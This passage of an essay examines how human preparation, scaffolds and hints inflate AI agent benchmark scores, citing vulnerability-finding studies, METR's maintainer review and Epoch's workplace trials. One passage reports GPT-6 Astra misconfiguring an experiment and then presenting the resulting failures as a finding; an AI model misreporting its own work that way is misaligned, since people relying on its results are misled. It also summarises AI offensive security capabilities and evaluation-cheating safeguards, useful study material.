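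Part of the decline came from careless formatting. Nearly half of the models the agents submitted for keypoints and walking broke the required format, so the researchers couldn't run them. The format instructions were the same as in the single-stage tests. A human colleague might have fixed some of these errors in minutes. The agents also did less thorough work. Claude Code trained its keypoint models for fewer rounds, and Codex stopped varying its training images, a standard technique it had used in every single-stage attempt.

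The single-stage tests gave the agent much more help than a list of steps would. The agent started each stage afresh, with correct inputs and only one thing to deliver. A control program could provide the fresh start without a person, but the study didn't try that.

### Supplying correct results partway through

In oracle ablations on the fully described jobs, Horstmann and colleagues also replaced the agents' body tracks with correct ones. Body tracking was the worst stage, but even with correct tracks the agents never passed on the final statistics, because the later stages were failing too.

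When the researchers supplied correct results for everything before the final stage, three of the six runs passed. Claude Code's statistical programs got 9.3 of the ten groups right on average, and Codex's got 8.3. Most of the failure had therefore come from the earlier stages. Claude Code's programs were still slightly worse than those it wrote when statistics was its only task, which got all ten groups right every time.

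The researchers had also improved the stage instructions after watching agents fail. The first keypoint programs were poor, so the researchers gave the agents the error measure and a target score. The agents then checked their own work against the target. For body tracking, the agents had neither a target nor labelled examples and had to judge the results themselves. They often looked at images of their output but missed obvious errors. Half of the eight attempts that went through several versions ended with a program worse than the first. Deciding how to measure success is part of a scientist's job, and the agents did much better at stages where someone had already done it.

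Some of the preparation simply made the test fairer. The repeated failures led the researchers to find mistakes in the scientists' reference programs, including flipped coordinates that would have caused correct answers to fail.

The study tested two models on one pipeline, with three attempts per setting, and newer models have since replaced both. Some verdicts were also close. The researchers graded gait segmentation by its agreement with the scientists' program, and Codex would have passed all three single-stage attempts if they had allowed a shortfall twice as large. The body-tracking failures missed the passing threshold by a wide margin. The general pattern seems plausible, but a current agent might lose much less.

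### Guided steps in security tests

Security researchers had already tried dividing tasks into steps for agents. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) used 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which a team looks for a weakness in a program and uses it to obtain a secret string called a flag. Each puzzle also had a guided version, with a series of questions leading up to the flag. In one puzzle, GPT-4o failed to identify the file that contained the weakness, but the next question included the file's name.

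Only four of the eight models captured more flags with guidance, while three captured fewer and one captured the same number. Llama 3.1 405B gained the most, rising from 7.5 to 15 per cent, a difference of three puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5 to 15 per cent, a difference of one. The models had a single attempt at each puzzle, so these changes may largely be chance. Guided agents also worked under different rules, with five moves for each question instead of 15 for the whole puzzle.

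Counting completed steps changed the apparent results much more. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8 per cent of the guiding questions correctly, more than any other model, but captured only 10 per cent of the flags with or without guidance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on unguided puzzles and GPT-4o on guided ones, so the top model depended on the measure used.

Those models are long out of date. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, essentially reached the top of the Cybench scale, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Agents still benefit from help on harder tests. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on realistic web applications and simulated company networks. More concrete hints, such as which pages had flaws and what kind, raised the success of GPT-5.5 with Codex from 16.1 to 33.0 per cent on the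 web applications and from 31.7 to 46.3 per cent on the networks.

This probably explains why hints helped there when the fly researchers' stage descriptions did not. The descriptions covered what the agent should do, whereas the hints supplied facts it would otherwise have had to discover. Continuing help from a person can help even more. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), an agent on the AutoPenBench test succeeded 21 per cent of the time alone and 64 per cent with human assistance.

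Newer agents can sometimes complete long chains of steps without help. *How good is Mythos?* describes a simulated network attack with 32 steps, built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in at least one of ten attempts. Epoch AI reports that it also finished a second simulation in three of ten attempts, when every other model had failed all ten. These results are a good reason not to treat the fly agents' failure as a lasting limit on long jobs.

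### Finding a flaw in one function or a whole codebase

People also argued about how much of the search humans had done in advance for Mythos Preview. Anthropic limited access to the model because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers gave an agent a project's entire source code and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one, separate copies examined different files, and a final copy checked the reports. The discoveries included a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. The researchers also showed that the model could write a working attack on another operating system, FreeBSD.

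In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort replied that much of this ability was already widely available. His company, AISLE, sells a competing system for finding flaws. He isolated the function that contained each flaw, explained its context, and gave it to eight small or inexpensive models. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw. Only one fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and the prompt for that flaw had pointed to the kind of calculation involved.

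Fort acknowledged that these results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve if they had to search on their own, but he argued that a good scaffold would narrow the search for them anyway. Others drew a stronger conclusion, as in The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a penetration tester, someone who looks for weaknesses in systems with their owners' permission, objects that people cited Fort's experiment as evidence for much more than he had claimed.

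The original FreeBSD test also contained no safe code, so a program that called all code flawed would have matched the perfect score, just as a program that always answered yes would have done on the chest X-ray questions. After a reader pointed out the lack of safe code, Fort gave six of the models the corrected function, three times each. One model correctly called it safe all three times, but three models called it flawed all three times.

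Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much isolating the flawed function helps models find the flaw. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning software, gave the same models first the whole file and then only the flawed function, eight times each. The table counts the attempts in which a model named the right flaw as its main finding and explained a substantial part of how it worked.

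| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, one function | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, one function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Opus 4.6 never succeeded when given the whole file and always succeeded when given only the function. Gemini's zeros are partly due to the strict standard, since it recognised the general nature of the FreeBSD flaw every time it saw the function alone. Even the whole-file test included some help, because someone had already picked the right file from a very large project.

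In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) also gave models the right file for each of six flaws connected with Mythos. The three models found the intended flaw in only 6 of 54 attempts, and five of those six successes were by GPT-5.5. The paper lists one of the other models as Claude Opus 4.7, but its identifier belongs to the much older Opus 4, so its poor result of one success shouldn't count against the newer model. The models usually proposed a plausible flaw in the right file, but not the one the developers had fixed. Some of those other flaws could be real, so the test may underestimate how useful the models would be to someone looking for any flaw.

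These experiments don't prove that the older models couldn't have made Anthropic's discoveries. Carlini and colleagues found the OpenBSD flaw in a search of about a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total. A model with a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw on each attempt would miss it in all eight attempts 66 per cent of the time. The three experiments also didn't include Mythos Preview, so they can't show how much better it would have done with the same file and number of attempts.

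In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the objection about isolated code with a scanner. It gives every file in a project to a cheap model, then has a model review the findings several times. Given the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 nano found the known flaw in two of three runs and correctly ignored the fixed version in all three. Fort then scanned about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core and got hundreds of possible flaws. People using coding assistants reviewed the most promising 30 to 40. Some were real, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed at least one that was still unfixed.

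This is much better evidence for Fort's position than the first experiment, because nobody had to know where a flaw was. But it doesn't show that cheap models match Mythos Preview. Fort doesn't report that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw, and he says it would probably miss many of the more complicated flaws his company has found. In *Antares* (2026), small models trained to locate flaws beat every other system on projects under 100 kilobytes, but their advantage narrowed as the projects grew.

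Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and assessed finding flaws separately from exploiting them. It judged Mythos Preview a clear advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but was less certain of the model's advantage in finding them. The number of serious flaws that 21 organisations reported rose sharply after the model's release, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws. Fort's experiments didn't ask the models to build working attacks, so they can't challenge Epoch's judgment about exploiting flaws, but they do support its doubt about finding them.

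### The scaffold as preparation

Fort also claims, more broadly, that the system around a model matters more than the model itself. People build this system, called the scaffold, before the test begins, so it is also a form of upstream curation. Epoch AI considers it the largest influence on scores in agent benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, switching only the scaffold changed the score by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model.

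The fly study shows that a scaffold can help one model and hurt another. Horstmann and colleagues repeated the single-stage tests with Terminus-2, a scaffold that works with either company's model. Across the seven stages, GPT-5.4 passed 12 of 21 attempts with Codex but only 6 with Terminus-2. Opus 4.6 passed 14 with Claude Code and 16 with Terminus-2. Opus 4.6 therefore led by two passes when each model used its own company's product and by ten when they shared a scaffold. Zhang and colleagues found a similar split in 2024. A more flexible terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5 to 20 per cent and lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5 to 10 per cent.

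Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and using leading products to find out what the best agents can do. The fly results suggest some caution about the first recommendation, because a shared scaffold isn't necessarily neutral.

A scaffold can also supply the plan that a weak model lacks. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (2025) tested a scaffold that guided models through a structured set of tasks on ten practice machines. With it, the share of steps completed by Llama-3-8B, a small model, rose from 13.5 to 71.8 per cent. GPT-4's share rose only from 75.7 to 78.6 per cent, so the gap between the two models shrank from 62.2 to 6.8 percentage points.

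However, a customer buys the scaffold along with the model. Someone who uses Codex gets OpenAI's tools and prompts every time, so no engineer has to write them again. The same reasoning applies to the software that prepares starting data for weather forecasts. Security companies also sell this kind of system. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes one from Microsoft that runs on several models and found 16 new flaws in Windows. If the scaffold comes with the product and works on new jobs unchanged, its contribution belongs in the product's score, but not in a claim about the model alone.

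That defence doesn't cover a scaffold built around one test. Engineers can study the tasks an agent fails, add advice that fixes those failures, and raise the score without making the agent any better at other work. Epoch AI warns that customising a scaffold for each model carries this risk. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a scaffold helps generally or only on the test, but running it unchanged on jobs its builders have never seen would show the difference. Fort's scanner passed a test of this kind when it found new flaws in FreeBSD. His first experiment could not have found new flaws, because someone had to know where each flaw was before cutting out the function.

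Many scaffolds fall between these extremes. The fly laboratory could write a control program that starts a new session for each of the seven stages and checks every file's format. If the laboratory analyses new videos every week, the program would soon save more work than it took to write, and the laboratory could fairly include it when measuring how well its system works. A laboratory that records brain activity in mice would have to write its own program.

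## Whole jobs compared with prepared tasks

Someone has to accept an agent's work before it is useful. In an open-source project, a maintainer reads each proposed code change and decides whether to merge it. SWE-bench Verified replaces the maintainer's review with automatic tests, which cost little to run and apply the same standard to every agent.

### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how many code changes that pass the benchmark's tests a maintainer would accept. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, three projects that supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, dating from June 2024 to September 2025, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the changes had passed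 the tests.

The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, and nobody told them whether a person or a model had written each one. They applied their usual standards, except that they did not penalize missing tests. Projects normally expect new code to come with tests, but the agents had not been instructed to write any. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that usually run during a review.

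Reviewers differ in strictness, and the same reviewer can be inconsistent. To allow for this, the study included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34 per cent into 50 per cent. On average, acceptance was 34.9 percentage points below the automatic score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply that the average model scored about 58 per cent on the tests, and that maintainers would have merged its work on about 23 per cent of the tasks, or 33 per cent after the adjustment.

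The adjustment rests on only 47 changes, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 per cent. The gap would be about 16 points at 55 per cent and 30 at 81 per cent, and the published error margins don't include this uncertainty. The adjustment also doesn't account for maintainers accepting bad work. If they sometimes do, dividing by 0.68 makes the models look better than they are.

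The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the reported problem or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing changes that failed to fix the problem. With Claude Opus 4, acceptance barely rose, but many tasks that had failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

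A more lenient standard made little difference. The study tried counting every change that maintainers rated more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable, a standard that about 85 per cent of the human changes met. The models still scored only about half as high as they did on the automatic tests.

METR cautions that the agents had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise. The human changes used as the baseline were final versions that a reviewer had already approved once. The study therefore doesn't show that the agents couldn't produce acceptable code. Its average also depends on a handful of reviewers. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer made all the decisions.

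### Freelance projects and office work

The human changes in that study averaged about 17 lines of code. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, tests much larger jobs. It has 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's and count the project as automated if the agent's is at least as good.

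When the index launched, the best agent automated 2.5 per cent of the projects. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 automated 16.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Its score is 15.8 per cent in the chart in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, compared with 8.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 for GPT-5.5. Some of Fable 5's projects were missing from the count. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 would score 14.6 per cent if it had failed them all, which implies that about 9 per cent were missing. Fable 5 failed most of the projects that were counted, so the missing ones probably matter little.

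Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) draws on the work of more than 250 experts, who submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and many require an agent to combine programming with professional desktop software. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scored 82 per cent on Terminal-Bench but below 50 per cent on the exam's easiest tier and below 10 per cent on its hardest. The mainstream agents tested averaged under 1 per cent on the hardest tier. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

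These are still prepared jobs. The experts who proposed tasks for Agents' Last Exam refined them with AI tools until each proposal specified the task, input files, software, expected result and grading method. Reviewers then accepted the proposals or sent them back for revision. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because there is nothing objective to check. They prefer asking the agent to reproduce an existing game, so that a program can compare the maps and characters. The freelance projects also come with a client's brief and files. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and GDPval are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

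Epoch AI ran tests closer to ordinary employment by giving models its own staff's work. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho gave AI several of his tasks, and it failed all of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* explains that the standard was whether he would want to use the result. In a larger trial in October, six models each attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) say in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee, and one attempt with no human help.

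In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't produce an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An experienced researcher would probably have recognised that the set-up was faulty.

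The trial's choice of tasks made the models look slightly worse. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try, and staff now partly automate that work. If every task counted equally, adding this one back with a perfect score would raise the leading models' average from 65 to about 68 per cent.

Epoch tested newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

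### Novices in a biology laboratory

Written tests compare even less directly with physical work. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps a beginner in the laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2 per cent completed the core set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

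Only about nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing in a dish), 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that those models didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, though it only weakly supports the conclusion that they gave no help.

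The test and the trial also measured different things. The test compared a model's answers with experts' answers, while the trial compared two groups of people. A participant who received perfect advice could still fail by contaminating a dish. To tell whether failures came from bad advice or poor lab technique, researchers could give a third group of novices instructions from an experienced biologist, which would be an oracle input in the sense used for question-answering systems. If that group also failed, better answers from a model wouldn't have helped much.

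### Separating preparation from everything else

Curation does not explain all of these gaps. METR's study varied only whether tests or maintainers graded the work. The agents received the same filtered tasks with the same clear descriptions either way, so the 24-point gap is in addition to anything the preparation added.

Terminal-Bench and Agents' Last Exam differ in almost every way, including the length of the work. An agent will usually fail a long task more often than a short one, even if people prepare both equally well, because mistakes compound over the hours as they do over the stages of a job.

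The rule for passing can produce a large gap by itself. The software company Rox tested 49 models on 36 sales tasks, and EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) reports that most leading models averaged about 85 to 91 per cent. But leading models fully completed only about 30 per cent of the tasks. If a model had an 89 per cent chance of meeting each of ten requirements, independently of the others, it would complete the whole task 31 per cent of the time. Similarly, in Epoch's trial, meeting 65 per cent of the requirements produced no finished work.

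To isolate the effect of preparation, researchers have to keep the model, the job, the time limit and the grading the same, and change only what people do beforehand. The RealSWE experiment came close, because it shortened the instructions for coding tasks and kept the original tests. Supplying the correct files in KramaBench also changed only one part of the job. A fuller design would vary the preparation and the judge together. These invented scores show what it could reveal:

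| Instructions | Automatic tests (%) | Maintainers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, written for the benchmark | 60 | 35 |
| As the developer first typed them | 50 | 20 |

Preparation explains only part of the 40-point gap between the advertised score of 60 and the 20 that a developer would experience. Complete instructions add 10 points under the tests and 15 under the maintainers' standard. Switching from the tests to the maintainers' standard lowers the score by 25 points with complete instructions and by 30 without them. Preparation makes more difference under the maintainers' standard because a vague request can lead to code that works but isn't what the maintainer wanted.

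In the real studies, shortening the instructions lowered scores by an average of 6.4 points, and changing the judge lowered them by 24. This suggests that the judge matters more than the instructions for software tasks, but the two studies used different models and tasks, and RealSWE removed only some of the preparation.

### Whether the gap closes

METR's study can also be used to track the gap over time, because it applied both standards to successive models. It calculated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need to do it.

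| Model | Changes that passed the tests, from 95 tasks | Time horizon by the tests (minutes) | Time horizon by the maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 | 8 |

The time horizons are rough because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks, and only the large difference between the last two columns is reliable. The gap between the test scores and the adjusted acceptance rate widened by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, so the increase could be chance. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the gap widened by 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

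Even if the gap really did widen in points, the quality of passing work need not have fallen. The average scores imply that maintainers would have rejected about 42 per cent of passing changes after the adjustment. If that share had stayed the same while the passing changes rose from 30 to 63, the gap would have grown from about 13 to 28 points in 15 months, or roughly 12 points a year, which is close to what the study measured. The most reasonable reading is that the gap held steady as a proportion of the score. Acceptance improved, but by fewer points than the automatic score.

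This gap was in grading, and the newest models measured are from September 2025. The nearest comparison for the effect of preparation is the experiment that gave models their instructions in pieces. GPT-4o lost 19 points, and newer models in 2026 still lost 14 to 22.

Models do seem to succeed at larger jobs eventually. On the Remote Labor Index, three successive leading Anthropic models scored 4.2, 8.3 and 15.8 per cent, nearly doubling each time, although the first used a different agent product, Claude Cowork, which may have affected its score. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3 per cent of the index's freelance projects when it had already scored 82 per cent on Terminal-Bench. Scores on a prepared test cannot exceed 100 per cent, so whole-job scores can catch up if they keep rising. Models once failed at Epoch's chart-making task and are now used for it daily, but Epoch's November trial shows that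 this is not yet true of much of the rest of the work.

### Tests that understate ability

Some evaluations make a system look worse than it would be in use. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems its maintainers found. The changes they reviewed also came from runs on an Epoch AI scaffold, where models tended to score lower than their companies reported. But METR guesses that this lowered the test scores and the maintainers' scores by similar amounts.

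Time limits can have the same effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent in about 75 minutes per task, and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent in about 40 minutes. A one-hour limit would probably cut off many of Sol's attempts and make the difference in ability between the two models look larger than it is.

Automatic grading can also reject good work, as OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks found. METR checked for this by showing maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. A maintainer would have accepted a failed change for only one of those tasks. The sample wasn't random, and it was small enough that the true rate could be almost one in five, but correcting for the measured rate barely changed the study's results.

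The lack of feedback is probably the most important objection. An employee who draws a cluttered chart gets comments and redraws it. In JarvisBench, asking a simulated user roughly one question per project greatly improved the best pair's score, so a single attempt with no conversation can badly underestimate what an agent and its user could achieve together. Feedback isn't always enough, though. Ho allowed two rounds of comments on one of his February tasks, and the AI still failed it.

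How much of this help a test should allow depends on who will use the result. A safety team that wants to know whether a model could help someone do harm should give it generous time, good tools and repeated attempts, because a determined person would. The biology trial's results with novices don't set an upper limit on what such a person could do, or on how much models released more than a year later could help. A software company considering an agent should allow the help its own staff can provide, and count the hours they spend providing it. If a maintainer could write a fix in half an hour, an agent saves no time if its version needs three ten-minute reviews before it is acceptable.

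## How evaluations should report the human work

Medicine has had rules for reporting this kind of preparation since 2003, when two dozen journals published STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) updated the checklist to 30 items. Authors must give their eligibility criteria and say whether they took every patient in turn, a random sample or whoever was convenient. They must explain how they handled unclear and missing results, and include a diagram showing how many people entered the study and how many dropped out at each stage.

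A diagram for the Liberian eye study would show how 1,589 adults were narrowed to the 1,198 used to calculate its accuracy. A reader could then calculate *k* and put bounds on the result. STARD has no rule for how to count unusable results, so authors can leave them out as long as they report doing so.

In September 2025, Sounderajah and colleagues published STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy-Artificial Intelligence), a 40-item checklist that adapts STARD to AI systems, in *Nature Medicine*. Authors must list excluded patients separately from excluded data, in the order they applied the exclusions. They must also say who labelled the data, how experienced the labellers were, and how the images were processed before the software received them. For the chest scan described at the start, following these rules should reveal the discarded blurred scan, the hand-picked slice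 and the adjusted brightness.

CONSORT-AI, published in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020), adds 14 items to the existing checklist for trials that randomly assign patients. If a patient qualifies for a trial but her scan is too poor for the software, researchers must report that as an exclusion of data. They must also report how they selected the inputs, how much of the data was poor or missing, and what happened to the patients affected. If a doctor chose which part of a tissue slide the software would analyse, they should disclose that and specify the expertise the job required.

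At the consensus meeting, 77 per cent of the experts voted for the original wording of the item on poor-quality data, just under the 80 per cent needed, but 97 per cent supported a reworded version. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* explains that rules about data need their own entry because they help readers tell software that works only in ideal conditions from software that also works in ordinary ones.

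Reviewers use QUADAS-2 to judge diagnostic studies. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging for Diagnosis of Mandibular Involvement* lists some of its questions, including whether a study avoided inappropriate exclusions and whether its analysis included all patients. According to *A meta-analysis of the value of MRI-based VBQ scores for evaluating osteoporosis*, a study has a low risk of bias in an area if every answer there is yes, and potential for bias if any answer is no. Reviewers answer "unclear" only when the study doesn't report enough to judge.

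*Can The 'Speed Bump Sign' Be a Diagnostic Tool for Acute Appendicitis?* applied the tool to four studies of whether pain when driving over a speed bump indicates appendicitis. None clearly stated who was excluded, so the reviewers rated that point unclear. They also saw a high risk of bias in two studies, because doctors had already judged that the patients had appendicitis.

These QUADAS-2 questions are about patients, so the answers can fail to show that images were removed. Suppose a nurse takes four photographs of each eye and a researcher keeps only the sharpest. Every patient is still in the analysis, so a reviewer could truthfully answer yes to both questions.

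### How often medical studies comply

Many diagnostic accuracy studies leave out the items that matter most here. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 papers in the journal *European Radiology* and found that fewer than 20 per cent explained how they handled unclear results. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of bedside ultrasound reported an average of 66 per cent of the STARD 2015 items.

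Enforcing a reporting standard may help. *Has the quality of reporting improved* compared papers in *Radiology* from before and after the journal made STARD mandatory. The share that said how they had sampled patients rose from 56 per cent (22 of 39 papers) to 93 per cent (25 of 27), while the share that gave eligibility criteria hardly changed (82 to 85 per cent). The rise in sampling reports is too large to be chance, but a comparison of two years at one journal can't prove that the rule caused it. Voluntary use seems to have done less. Bossuyt and colleagues cite an average gain of 1.4 more items reported after the original STARD appeared.

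Reports of AI trials are weakest in describing their inputs. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) checked 74 reports, nearly all of trials of language models, against the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline. Only 4.1 per cent fully reported which inputs were eligible, and only 12.2 per cent fully reported how inputs were selected. Of the 72 reports that should have explained how researchers handled poor-quality inputs, none did so fully.

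The figure is zero partly because a report had to satisfy every applicable question on a list of eight. But when Ko and colleagues gave partial credit, the average was still only 5.3 per cent, compared with 46.2 per cent for selecting inputs. They also cite a review in which 65 earlier AI trials followed a median of 90 per cent of the checklist, so a report can score well overall and still have a gap on inputs.

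Ko and colleagues argue that the rules on inputs don't fit chatbots well. The rules were written with scans and heart traces in mind, which have a measurable quality, whereas a chatbot receives whatever a person types during the trial. That criticism of the wording is fair, but a message that leaves out the main symptom is also a poor input, and the Oxford trial with the public showed how often people write one. Researchers could count such messages. In 17 of the 74 reports, researchers used vignettes or standard scenarios, and they could easily have said who wrote the cases and what the cases left out.

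### Documentation and checklists for general AI tests

Outside medicine, the best-known model for documenting data is *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2021 article by Timnit Gebru and colleagues. It lists questions for a dataset's makers about where the data came from, how they sampled and cleaned it, who did the work, and whether they kept the raw version. Honest answers would reveal much of the case selection and cleaning. But a datasheet describes the data, so it can omit help that people give later, such as writing a plan for an agent or adjusting a scaffold to the test.

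*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for tests of agents. Its two main standards are that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and that the grader should pass the agent if and only if it solved the task. In τ-bench, a customer-service test, 38 per cent of the airline tasks were deliberately impossible, and on these the grader passed any agent that left the bookings unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38 per cent, more than one based on GPT-4o.

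The checklist would have caught many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, such as wrong answers and hidden requirements. It also encourages some upstream curation, since designers are supposed to state software versions and answer formats in the instructions. That makes grading fairer but makes the instructions less like what a developer would type. A benchmark could meet both standards and still contain only neatly defined tasks.

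The checklist also covers reporting. Designers should document how they dealt with flaws and estimate how much the remaining ones affect scores. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks, and none met every reporting criterion. They use BIRD, the database test, to illustrate good reporting. BIRD's makers label scores that relied on written hints, but later work found errors in many of its questions, so open reporting doesn't guarantee a sound test.

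Bean and colleagues end their review of 445 benchmarks with eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. Designers should say what they left out of their definition of an ability, choose benchmark items by random or stratified sampling (drawing a set number from each group), and analyse the errors models make. They should publish the completed checklists and give a reason for every checklist item they skipped.

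A team that modifies an older benchmark should report scores on both versions, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o when it filtered SWE-bench. Without the score on the original set, nobody outside OpenAI could have estimated how GPT-4o did on the discarded tasks. Of the recommendations, this one would reveal the most about filtering. They would reveal less about a benchmark built from scratch, and they don't cover the hours people spent preparing inputs or any help they gave during a run.

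### Transcripts and audit trails

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, evaluates AI for the government. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that evaluators use AI tools to help them read transcripts, which are records of what an agent received and did during a test, and that they share transcripts where they can. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't make clear which setting was preferred, so CAISI discovered the difference from other evaluators' transcripts.

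Transcripts can show hints in the prompt, a list of steps, the tools available and any message from a person during the run, but not which tasks someone removed beforehand. If someone corrected a spreadsheet before the run, the transcript will contain only the corrected version.

CAISI also advises benchmark designers to document what an agent may use and what rules it must follow. Its own instructions for a security test had forbidden agents to look up "any additional information" about a flaw. That ruled out reading the target program's source code, which human researchers often do, so CAISI rewrote the rule to allow it. Scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable, and readers can't tell that unless the wording is reported.

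Other official advice mostly covers what happens after a benchmark exists. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes three stages in a NIST draft: setting goals and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. A July document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests or interpret the results. Test builders make most of the choices about cases and inputs while building the test.

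*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) comes closest to covering those choices. It proposes one rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would also apply to companies' private benchmarks. The trail would show how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the grading tests require, and what the designers did to limit leaks into training data. It would also include a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

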